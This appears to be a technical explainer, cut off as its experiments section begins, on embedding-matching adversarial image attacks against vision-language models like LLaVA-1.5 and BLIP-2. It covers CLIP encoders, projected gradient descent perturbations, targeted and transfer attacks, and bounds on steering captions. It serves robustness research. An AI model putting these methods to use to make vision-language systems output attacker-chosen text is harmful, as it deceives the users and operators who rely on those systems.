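# Embedding-matching attacks on vision-language captioning and chat models

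## How vision-language models read images, and where the attack enters

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, and produces a caption or an answer to a question about the picture. Many of these models join two networks. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model turns those vectors and the user's words into a reply. The embedding of an image or a text is the vector or set of vectors that an encoder uses to represent it. Images with similar content usually have embeddings close together, even when their pixels differ a lot.

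An embedding-matching attack targets the image encoder. For example, an attacker might change the pixel values of a photo of a dog on a lawn by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that the photo's embedding moves towards that of a red sports car. The language model gets information about the picture only from this embedding, so if the match is good enough, it writes something like "a red sports car parked on a street". The attacker may never have interacted with the language model. The attack is possible because of the way engineers build these models, but experiments must determine how good the match has to be and how much of the reply the attacker then controls.

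### One photo, step by step

LLaVA-1.5 is an open chat model with few enough parts that we can trace the dog photo through all of them. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a public vision encoder, a public language model and a small network connecting them.

The photo enters the model as a grid of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 338,688 numbers that an attacker can change.

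The encoder is a Vision Transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) adapted from language models. It cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch roughly as a language model treats a word. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, with patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses patches of 14 pixels, so the photo becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 × 3), which a learned linear map converts into a vector of 1,024. The encoder also adds a learned position vector, because the patch's own vector doesn't record where in the photo it came from.

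The model adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. It belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The 577 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the "Large" size of the design. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every vector take in information from all the others. By the end, the class token serves as a single summary of the image. The other 576 vectors, the patch tokens, each still correspond to one small square of the photo but also carry context from the rest of it. A change to the pixels in one corner can therefore shift all 577 outputs.

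LLaVA-1.5 passes on the patch tokens and leaves out the class token. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that, in a version with a large language model, the encoder outputs a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. A projector then converts each row into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the vectors this language model uses for words. The language model therefore receives the photo as 576 vectors in the same format as the vectors for the user's question, and it writes its reply one word (or piece of a word) at a time.

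Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole chain in one line:

$$y = L(M(f(I)),\,T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $f$ the vision encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language model, $T$ the user's text and $y$ the reply. The image appears in the formula only inside $f(I)$, so if two pictures produced the same output from $f$, the model could not distinguish them, whatever the user asked. The encoder's output for a perturbed dog photo can get close to its output for a sports car photo but never matches it exactly, and the formula does not show how close is enough for the attack to work.

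### CLIP, and why so many models share it

LLaVA-1.5's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length in a shared space, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence.

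The training task is matching. Take a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and compute the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The result is a table of $N \times N$ scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image $i$, with vector $u_i$, and texts with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the loss is

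$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when the image's own text scores far above all the others. A mirror-image loss makes each text pick out its own image, and CLIP's training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every dog photo had to match its own caption against 32,767 wrong ones. This is called contrastive training. Nobody had to label the images with categories, and the method never asks the network to write a caption, which would have taken far more computation.

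Because images and text share an embedding space, an attacker who wants the model to describe the dog as a sports car can aim for the embedding of a photo of a sports car (an image target) or of the words "a red sports car" (a text target). In CLIP's Vision Transformers, training compares text with a vector derived from the class token. The patch tokens that LLaVA passes to its language model are not directly compared with text, so it matters a good deal which vectors the attack matches.

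Builders of later models took over CLIP's encoder and usually froze its weights, meaning that further training did not change them. The main reason is that freezing greatly reduces the computation needed for training. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason, which is that freezing protects against catastrophic forgetting, where a network that trains on new data can lose what it already knew. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages. For LLaVA-1.5, the full training took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

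Because OpenAI published CLIP's weights, anyone who knows that a chat model contains an unchanged CLIP encoder can download an exact copy of the part that reads images and use it to compute precisely how each pixel affects the encoder's output. Fine-tuning or replacing the language model does not change the encoder.

### Three ways of connecting the two halves

Between encoder and language model there has to be some bridge, and designs differ in how much of the encoder's output gets across.

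LLaVA has the simplest projector. The original model multiplies each patch token by a learned matrix, $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is the encoder's output and $H$ is the sequence of vectors that the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. Both versions convert each patch token into one vector without mixing patches.

BLIP-2, from Salesforce Research, uses a separate network of 188 million parameters called the Q-Former. Its 32 learned query vectors each collect information from the encoder's output through attention. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder (the Large size with 14-pixel patches) and a smaller image, its input is 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it reduces the quantity of numbers by a factor of about ten. Li and colleagues intended this reduction as a bottleneck.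 They first trained the Q-Former on image-text pairs to extract what is relevant to text, then attached it to a frozen language model through a linear layer. The linear layer's outputs go in front of the user's words.

DeepMind's Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) also compresses its visual input, using a "Perceiver Resampler" to reduce each image or video to 64 vectors. New layers inserted between the existing layers of a frozen language model let the text draw on these vectors at many depths, an arrangement called cross-attention. The vectors are therefore not placed in the input sequence with the words. Each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original language model and takes in visual information gradually as the gates open during training.

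Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo's image encoder, a convolutional network called NFNet, on their own data with the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) released an open replication, *OpenFlamingo*, with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Leveraging OpenFlamingo for Multimodal Embedding Analysis of C2C Car Parts Data* (2025) identifies their encoder as a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. An attack computed on that encoder therefore targets the exact encoder in OpenFlamingo but only a similar one in Flamingo.

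| Model | Vision encoder (frozen) | Bridge | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one linear layer | one vector per patch, among the words |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | two-layer network | 576 vectors, among the words |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | Q-Former and a linear layer | 32 vectors, in front of the words |
| Flamingo | NFNet-F6 | Perceiver Resampler and cross-attention | 64 vectors, through added layers |

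All the bridges come after the encoder, so in every one of these models a change in the embedding could affect the text. The architecture alone isn't enough to tell whether a bottleneck would filter out part of a perturbation or pass on the sports car's features and discard what remains of the dog's.

### How an attacker computes the change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a network make a mistake, that leaves the input looking the same to a person. If $\delta$ is the change to an image $I$, the altered image is $I + \delta$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes "looking the same" precise by fixing a set of allowed perturbations in advance. The usual set allows each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$. This limit is the perturbation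 budget. Researchers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets appear as fractions. A budget of 8/255 means that each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3 per cent of the range.

That limit only approximates what people notice. The same 8-step change can be invisible in grass but faintly visible in a clear sky.

The standard way of finding a good perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate in which some quantity changes as that value rises. For the dog photo, let the quantity be $D$, the distance between the photo's embedding and the sports car's. Each step of the method is then

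$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x^{t}))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the projection, which puts any value that has left the allowed range back at its edge. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign, because their attacker wants to increase a classifier's error. Here the attacker wants to shrink a distance.

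With a budget of 8, a red value that was 120 in the original photo may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose earlier steps have brought it to 127 and the gradient is now −0.003, so raising the value a little would reduce the distance to the sports car's embedding. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so it raises the value by the full step size, say 2, to 129. The projection then brings it back to the limit of 128. The method updates the other 338,687 values in the same way at the same time, the encoder computes a new embedding, and the cycle repeats.

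The effect comes from hundreds of thousands of small changes to the image, each pushing the embedding slightly in the same direction. The technique is old for this field, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

### Matching an embedding or raising the probability of a text

Projected gradient descent will optimise whatever quantity the attacker supplies, and attacks on vision-language models differ mainly in that choice. An encoder-only attack computes its perturbation from a vision encoder alone. In the embedding-matching form it solves

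$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; 1 - \cos\big(f(I+\delta),\, e^*\big)$$

where $e^*$ is the target embedding. Some studies use the squared distance in place of the cosine. An end-to-end attack instead follows gradients from the language model's output all the way back to the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{i} \log p\big(y^*_i \mid I+\delta,\, T,\, y^*_{<i}\big)$$

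Here $y^*$ is the text the attacker wants, $y^*_i$ is its $i$-th word and $y^*_{<i}$ is the words before that one. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly this text. If the model gives "a", "red", "sports" and "car" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the phrase has a probability of 0.036, and the attack adjusts pixels to raise that probability. Liu and colleagues used nearly the same expression to train LLaVA, changing the weights to make the right answer more probable. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to make the attacker's chosen answer more probable.

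The encoder-only objective takes much less computation. A Vision Transformer of the Large size has about 307 million parameters, while the language model in the larger LLaVA-1.5 has 13 billion, and an end-to-end attack must run forwards and backwards through both at every step. The encoder-only objective also omits the user's text $T$, so one perturbed photo is meant to work for any question. An end-to-end attack optimises for the prompts the attacker had available, and may or may not work for others.

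The end-to-end attack, on the other hand, optimizes directly for the output text the attacker wants. It can aim for text that no picture depicts, such as a particular web address or a refusal. An encoder-only attack has to find a picture or sentence whose embedding carries the desired content, then rely on the projector and the language model to turn that content into the right words. This requirement is modest in the dog example, because the model would describe a sports car if given a real photo of one.

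### Access and goals

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the whole model's architecture and weights, can use either objective. If the attacker has only the encoder, as is typical when a product is built on an unchanged public CLIP, they cannot use the end-to-end objective on the victim model itself.

An attacker with no access to any part of the victim model has to compute the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. The surrogate can be an encoder or a complete vision-language model, so an end-to-end attack can transfer too. Some black-box attackers send the victim many queries and estimate gradients from the replies. Zhang and colleagues study the stricter zero-query setting, in which the attacker computes everything on a public model such as CLIP without querying the victim beforehand.

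Zhang and colleagues split the transfer of an encoder-only attack into two conditions. First, the perturbation has to change the output of the victim's encoder, which may have a different patch size or training data. Second, that change has to persist through the projector and the language model and alter the reply. An attack can fail at either point, and the failure rate alone is not enough to tell which.

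Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong, whether the dog photo is described as "a cat on a sofa" or the model produces nonsense. Its encoder-only form has no $e^*$ and pushes the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the chosen one, here the sports car. This is much harder because few of the possible wrong outputs for a dog photo mention a car, so results for the two goals shouldn't be compared directly.

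### How studies measure success

The measures in this literature mostly come from research on caption quality, and they were not designed for images that deceive an encoder.

CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced, rates how well a caption fits an image. With $c$ for the caption's CLIP embedding and $v$ for the image's, it is

$$2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

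The formula multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because the observed cosines between images and captions ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying stretches the scores over roughly 0 to 1. The measure doesn't require human-written captions. It can mislead when used to evaluate attacks. If the formula uses the perturbed image and the same CLIP model that the attacker fooled, "a red sports car" gets a high score as a description of the dog.

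Attack studies therefore often use "CLIP score" to mean the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of the model's caption and the target sentence. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions*, a 2023 paper on caption quality, uses the same text-to-text comparison with human captions as the reference. The text-to-text score avoids using the perturbed image, but its values are not comparable with those of the image-to-text formula.

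CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) compares a caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the texts share and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset, so "golden retriever" counts for much more than "sitting on a". The score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the caption and of each human reference. A later variant, CIDEr-D, adds safeguards against padding and repetition and multiplies the result by 10. Captioning papers commonly report scores on a scale where good models exceed 100. After an untargeted attack, a fall in CIDEr shows that the caption no longer resembles what people wrote, but not what the new caption describes, if anything.

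Answer accuracy is the usual measure for questions about images. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set up the task of answering open-ended questions about pictures, and the widely used second version of their dataset has ten human answers to each question. An answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and a third of a point for each person if fewer did (*Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures*, 2020). If two people wrote "light gray" and eight wrote "gray", a model that answers "light gray" scores 0.67. Models also make mistakes on clean images, so accuracy under attack is meaningful only when compared with accuracy without the attack.

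Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion of success. It is the figure most readily quoted in papers and the hardest to compare between them, because the criteria differ. Suppose a model captions the perturbed dog photo "a dog sitting next to a red car". A study that searches the caption for the word "car" would count this as a success, as would one that only checks whether the caption is wrong. A study that requires the target scene, with no trace of the original, would count it as a failure.

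## What theory says about matching an embedding

The formula for the whole chain implies that the model treats two photos identically if their encoder outputs are identical. Real attacks achieve only a near match, for which the guarantees are much weaker and depend on which vectors the attacker matched.

### An exact match

Each word of a reply depends on the words before it, so the probability of a whole reply $y$ of $N$ words is a product:

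$$p(y \mid H, T) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, H,\, T)$$

Here $H$ is the set of vectors from the projector and $T$ is the user's text. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language models in this form, which has no term for the pixels.

If the altered photo's vectors $H'$ equal the target photo's vectors $H^*$, the probabilities for the first word of the reply are the same for both photos. Whichever word the model picks, the probabilities for the second word are also the same, and so on to the end of the reply. The argument does not depend on $T$, so it holds for any prompt, including "Describe this image" and "What colour is the car?" Two replies can still differ, because chat models often pick words at random from the distribution, but they differ no more than two replies to the real car photo would.

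An attacker almost certainly can't match a LLaVA-1.5 embedding exactly. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 589,824 numbers, and the attacker can adjust only 338,688 pixel values, each within a narrow range. An exact match would therefore have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns, which is normally impossible. In BLIP-2, the Q-Former reduces the image to 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers, while a 224-pixel image has 150,528 pixel values. These counts don't rule out an exact match to the Q-Former's output, though the perturbation budget still might. To look for such a match, an attacker would have to compute gradients through the Q-Former, which an attack on the encoder alone does not do.

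### Near matches through a linear projector

The original LLaVA has the easiest projector to analyse, because it multiplies every patch token by the same matrix $W$. Let $Z^*$ hold the target photo's patch tokens, one per column, let $Z'$ hold the altered photo's, and let $E = Z' - Z^*$ be the error that the attack has left. The language model's inputs then differ by

$$H' - H^* = WZ' - WZ^* = WE$$

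If the projector also adds a constant vector to each result, the constant cancels in the subtraction.

A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. Call the smallest factor $\sigma_{\min}$ and the largest $\sigma_{\max}$ (for a matrix like LLaVA's, with more outputs than inputs, these are its smallest and largest singular values). Each column $e_i$ of the error then satisfies

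$$\sigma_{\min}\|e_i\| \;\leq\; \|We_i\| \;\leq\; \sigma_{\max}\|e_i\|$$

Squaring these inequalities, adding them up over all patches and taking the square root gives the same statement for the whole image:

$$\sigma_{\min} D \;\leq\; \|H' - H^*\|_F \;\leq\; \sigma_{\max} D, \qquad D = \|E\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The direction of the error determines where the projected difference falls between the two limits. An attacker who looks only at the encoder can measure $D$ but cannot tell which directions the projector will magnify.

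Attack papers usually report cosines, but a high cosine can still leave a large $D$. The distance between two vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ times that length, so a cosine of 0.9 leaves a difference of 45 per cent of the vector's length, and 0.99 leaves 14 per cent. Cosine also does not depend on the vectors' lengths. CLIP rescales its image and text vectors to length 1 before comparing them, but LLaVA's projector receives patch tokens at their original lengths, so a cosine of 1 is an exact match only if the lengths are also equal.

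### Disruption and steering need different bounds

Mei and colleagues use the lower of the two limits. Their attack is untargeted and works on the patch tokens. In this setting $\Delta z_v$ is the difference between the altered and the clean photo's patch tokens, and $\Delta z_m$ is the corresponding difference after the projector. Proposition 1 states that if $\|\Delta z_v\|_F \geq \Delta$ and $\sigma_{\min} > 0$, then

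$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}\Delta \;>\; 0$$

So the projector cannot erase the disturbance. The condition $\sigma_{\min} > 0$ is plausible because LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 or more, whereas a projector with fewer outputs than inputs would always lose changes in some directions. Mei and colleagues report a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, so a feature change of size 10 would have a size of at least about 5.97 after projection.

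That number comes from LLaVA-1.5, to which the proposition doesn't strictly apply. The model's two-layer projector has a nonlinear function called GELU between the layers. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero, so the difference between inputs of −5 and −8 almost disappears. The projector also has two matrices, and one singular value can't give a lower bound for the whole network. A looser upper bound still holds. Because GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, the projected difference is at most 1.13 times $D$ times the largest stretching factors of both matrices. But Mei and colleagues rely on the lower bound, which doesn't carry over to LLaVA-1.5. Their measurements give some support for their approach, since the differences before and after the projector grew together as they raised the perturbation budget.

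Even where Proposition 1 holds, it guarantees only that the language model's input changes. The reply may stay the same if the model is insensitive to that change. If the reply does change, the proposition does not determine what the new reply will be.

Steering the model to "a red sports car" takes more. The attacker needs $Z'$ to be close to $Z^*$, the projector to keep the two close, which is what the upper bound provides, and a language model that is stable near the target's vectors. One way to write the last two requirements together is

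$$\big|\log p(y \mid H', T) - \log p(y \mid H^*, T)\big| \;\leq\; K\,\sigma_{\max}\,D$$

where $K$ is the fastest rate at which the log-probability of the reply can change near $H^*$. If $K\sigma_{\max}D$ is small, the altered photo gets almost the same reply as a real photo of the car. The lower bound now works against the attacker, since no part of the remaining error vanishes in the projector.

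Small changes in the model's log-probabilities often leave its caption unchanged. Suppose that, given the real car photo, the model assigns "car" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" a probability of 0.01 at some point in its caption. The log-probabilities differ by about 4.1, so a model that always picks the more probable word still chooses "car" over "dog" as long as each log-probability moves by less than about 2.05. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and every later word then depends on the wrong one. Because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words, $K$ tends to grow with the reply's length. A short caption should therefore be easier to steer than a detailed description.

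Mei and colleagues state the upper bound as a step in a later proof, but they don't use it to analyse targeted attacks. The algebra also doesn't give a value for $K$. End-to-end attacks succeed because the mapping from pixels to words is very sensitive in some directions, so there is no reason to assume that $K$ is small everywhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given near match is good enough.

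### The class token and the patch tokens

So far, $D$ has measured the error in the patch tokens. Many attacks instead match the class token, which LLaVA-style models discard. A good match on the class token may leave the patch tokens far from the target's.

The details depend on which layer of the encoder a model reads. By default, LLaVA takes its visual features from layer −2, the second-to-last, according to the *LLaVa* page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains software for running them. The configuration of a later LLaVA version, also on Hugging Face, has the same setting. The encoder has 24 layers, so the language model receives the patch tokens from layer 23.

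Liu and colleagues tested this choice when they built the original LLaVA. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, features from the layer before the last gave 90.92 per cent accuracy, against 89.96 per cent for features from the last layer. They guessed that the last layer concentrates more on global, abstract properties of the image and the layer before it more on local detail. *GalLoP* (2024), a paper on adapting CLIP to new tasks, gives a related reason. CLIP's training signal reaches only the class token at the end of the network, so the last layer's patch tokens are of low quality. The patch tokens one layer earlier do get a training signal, because the class token draws on them in the last layer.

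CLIP's last layer thus computes the final class token from the patch tokens that LLaVA passes on and the class token's own previous value. If all 577 vectors matched after layer 23, the final class token would have to match too. But a match in CLIP's shared space does not guarantee that the patch tokens match. That space has 768 dimensions in this version, according to Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, and 768 numbers cannot determine the 589,824 numbers in the patch tokens.

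For example, suppose an image has two patches, and each patch token has two numbers, the first for how much the patch looks like a car and the second for how much it looks like road. In the target, one patch shows the car and the other shows the road. In the altered image, both patches are half car and half road. The summary vector is the plain average of the patch tokens, and the projector is $W = \mathrm{diag}(2,\, 0.5)$, which doubles the first number and halves the second.

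| | Target | Altered image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Patch 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Patch 1 after $W$ | (2, 0) | (1, 0.25) | (−1, 0.25) |
| Patch 2 after $W$ | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.25) | (1, −0.25) |

An attack that matched only the average would appear completely successful. The distance between the patch tokens is still $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$, and the projector increases it to $\sqrt{2 \times (1 + 0.0625)} \approx 1.46$. This is in the upper half of the range the bounds allow, 0.5 to 2, because much of the error lies along the direction that $W$ doubles. The language model would receive two identical vectors, with no information about which patch holds the car.

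The real CLIP model computes its class token from the patches over 24 layers, using attention weights that depend on the image rather than a plain average. An attack that moves the class token to its target will usually move some of the patch tokens in a useful direction too. The example shows only that the patch tokens need not reach their targets. In a design such as BLIP-2's, the Q-Former reads all 257 vectors, and an attack on the class token directly matches only one of them.

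### VEAttack's estimate of the difference

Mei and colleagues try to put a number on how little the patch tokens move when an attacker aims at the class token. Their Proposition 2 compares two attacks. One changes the class token, and the change spreads back to the image and forward again to the patch tokens. The other changes the patch tokens directly. If both produce the same amount of change in the vectors they aim at, then for an image with $n$ patches the proposition gives

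$$\frac{\text{change in LLM input, class-token attack}}{\text{change in LLM input, patch-token attack}} \;\leq\; \frac{3 + \epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \epsilon_V \ll 1$$

With 256 patches the ratio would be at most about 0.19, and with LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches about 0.125.

The factor of 3 comes from a single attention layer. Assume that every token gives equal weight, $1/(n+1)$, to every token in the layer, and that the layer's value matrix $W_V$ (the matrix that transforms what a token contributes to the others) stretches vectors by at most $\sigma_V$. The layer adds its result to the token's previous value, an arrangement called a residual connection. A change of size $d$ in the output class token, traced backwards, goes almost entirely into the class token's own input, and each patch gets at most about $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$. Running the layer forwards again changes each patch in three ways:

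- the altered class token contributes about $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$;
- the $n$ altered patches together contribute about $\sigma_V^2 d/(n+1)$;
- the patch's own change, carried over by the residual connection, contributes about $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$.

With $\sigma_V = 1$ the sum is $3d/(n+1)$ for each patch. The Frobenius norm of $n$ such changes is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or roughly $3d/\sqrt{n}$.

Some of the assumptions affect only the constant. Mei and colleagues measured the norm of $W_V$ in the encoder's last layer as 1.23. Their formula then gives $2 \times 1.23 + 1.23^2 \approx 3.97$, so the numerator should be about 4, and $\epsilon_V$ is nearly 1 instead of much smaller than 1. For 576 patches, this raises the ratio from 0.125 to about 0.17. The proof also assumes the projector receives the last layer's patch tokens, while LLaVA uses those from the layer before. Applying the same reasoning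 one layer earlier would leave only the backward change, about $\sigma_V/\sqrt{n}$, so this mismatch doesn't weaken the conclusion.

The assumption of equal attention is harder to accept. If the class token gave nearly all its weight to a few patches, the change in those patches would be about $\sigma_V d$ regardless of the number of patches in the image, and the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ would disappear. *PA-Attack*, a follow-up by Mei, Wang and colleagues, reports significant token redundancy. This fits poorly with all patches counting equally, although redundancy is not a direct measurement of attention.

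Mei and colleagues assume that the size of the change stays the same from layer to layer through the 23 layers before the last. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the encoder's weakness to perturbations is concentrated in particular components, so the change is unlikely to be spread evenly through the network.

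A more basic difficulty is that the proof puts most of the change into the class token's own input. An attacker who controls only pixels can't do this directly, because the class token starts out the same for every image and a perturbation can reach it only through the patch tokens. In a single-layer encoder, the result would reverse. The class token would receive the average of the patch changes, so moving it by $d$ would require patch changes with a combined size of at least about $\sqrt{n}\,d/\sigma_V$, or nearly 20 times $d$ for 576 patches. In a 24-layer encoder, the class token receives changes from the patches at every layer, so neither figure applies directly.

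The last step of the proof has a gap as well. Mei and colleagues compare the lower bounds on the two changes in the language model's input and treat the ratio of these bounds as a bound on the ratio of the changes. That doesn't follow. The class-token attack might produce a change near its upper limit and the patch-token attack one near its lower limit. The bound that does follow from their inequalities is

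$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} \cdot \frac{3 + \epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the two-patch example, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is 4. With 576 patches and a numerator of 3, a ratio of 8 is enough to raise the bound to 1, where it no longer shows that the class-token attack is weaker.

The advice to attack patch tokens has better support than the proof. Mei and colleagues found that, at equal pixel budgets, attacking the patch tokens directly changed those tokens and the projected vectors much more than attacking the class token did. It also did more damage to LLaVA-1.5's captions and answers. One would expect this from an attack that optimises the vectors the model uses, whether or not a factor of $3/\sqrt{n}$ applies.

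### The modality gap and text targets

A text target is a single vector with no patch tokens, so the attacker can only move the image's class-token vector towards it. Text targets therefore have the same problem as class-token matching, as well as a second one.

CLIP's training gives the impression that a photo of a car and the words "a red sports car" end up in nearly the same place. They don't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the space, and named the separation the modality gap. They define it as the difference between the centre of the image vectors $u_i$ and the centre of the text vectors $v_i$, all scaled to length 1:

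$$\vec{\Delta}_{\mathrm{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

This difference has length 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photos from the MSCOCO dataset. Liang and colleagues also report an average cosine of 0.47 between two CLIP image vectors and 0.51 between two text vectors. If the three figures are for the same version of CLIP, they imply an average cosine between a photo and a randomly chosen caption of about $(0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2)/2 \approx 0.15$. Correct captions have higher cosines with their photos, but the cosines Hessel and colleagues observed between images and captions reached only about 0.4. A typical pair of unrelated photos is therefore closer together in CLIP's space than a photo and its own caption.

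CLIP works despite this because its loss depends only on how a caption scores relative to the others in the batch. Adding the same vector $c$ to every text vector adds $u_i \cdot c$ to every score for photo $i$, and the softmax cancels it, apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors to length 1.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. Deep networks tend to place all their outputs in a narrow cone, even with random weights and random-noise inputs. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Each random initialisation produces a different cone, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start apart. Training then keeps them apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted the trained image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss rose at CLIP's learned temperature of 1/100, and the original gap of 0.82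 gave the lowest loss. This effect faded at higher temperatures. In a small simulation, it also depended on mismatched pairs, where an image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own. They also trained two models from scratch. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they reduced the gap to 0.04 before training, and it widened to 0.75.

Later work disputes what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the proposed factors in an idealised simulation and still found a gap at the end of training, so it argues for the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other explanations, including insufficient training and an information imbalance between images and captions. The gap itself is not in dispute, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026)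 still describes it as pronounced in many CLIP-style models.

The location of the gap matters more to an attacker than its cause. An attacker who targets an image moves the altered photo's embedding towards that of a real photo. The projector and the language model were trained on the features of real photos, so the closer the embedding gets, the more their input resembles their training data. An attacker who targets text moves the embedding out of the region of image vectors, towards a point where there may be no photos. Raising the cosine from 0.15 to 0.4 could be enough for CLIP to rank "a red sports car" as the best label for the dog photo. Raising it further may produce features unlike those of any photo, even one of a car, and the language model has not been trained to describe such features. Theory therefore predicts that text targets will work worse than image targets, and experiments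 on captions and jailbreaks support this.

An attacker could try to correct for the gap by adding $\vec{\Delta}_{\mathrm{gap}}$ to the text vector before matching it. This moves the target into the image region on average, but a constant shift can't add details that the sentence leaves out, such as the angle of the car or the street behind it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training, by a constant shift or by deleting the dimensions most responsible for it, can make CLIP perform worse on other tasks. The corrected target is also only one vector, so the 576 patch tokens still have no targets of their own.

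## Experiments that redirect captions and answers

Most experiments on how far a near match can steer a reply build on AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested on six captioning and chat models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. The attacker sees only the victim model's text output, can't edit the user's question, and wants the reply to mean the same as one chosen sentence.

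### Three objectives

Let $t^*$ be the chosen sentence, for instance "a red sports car parked on a street", and let $f$ and $g$ be the surrogate's image and text encoders. The most obvious objective uses the sentence itself as the target, so the target embedding is $e^* = g(t^*)$.

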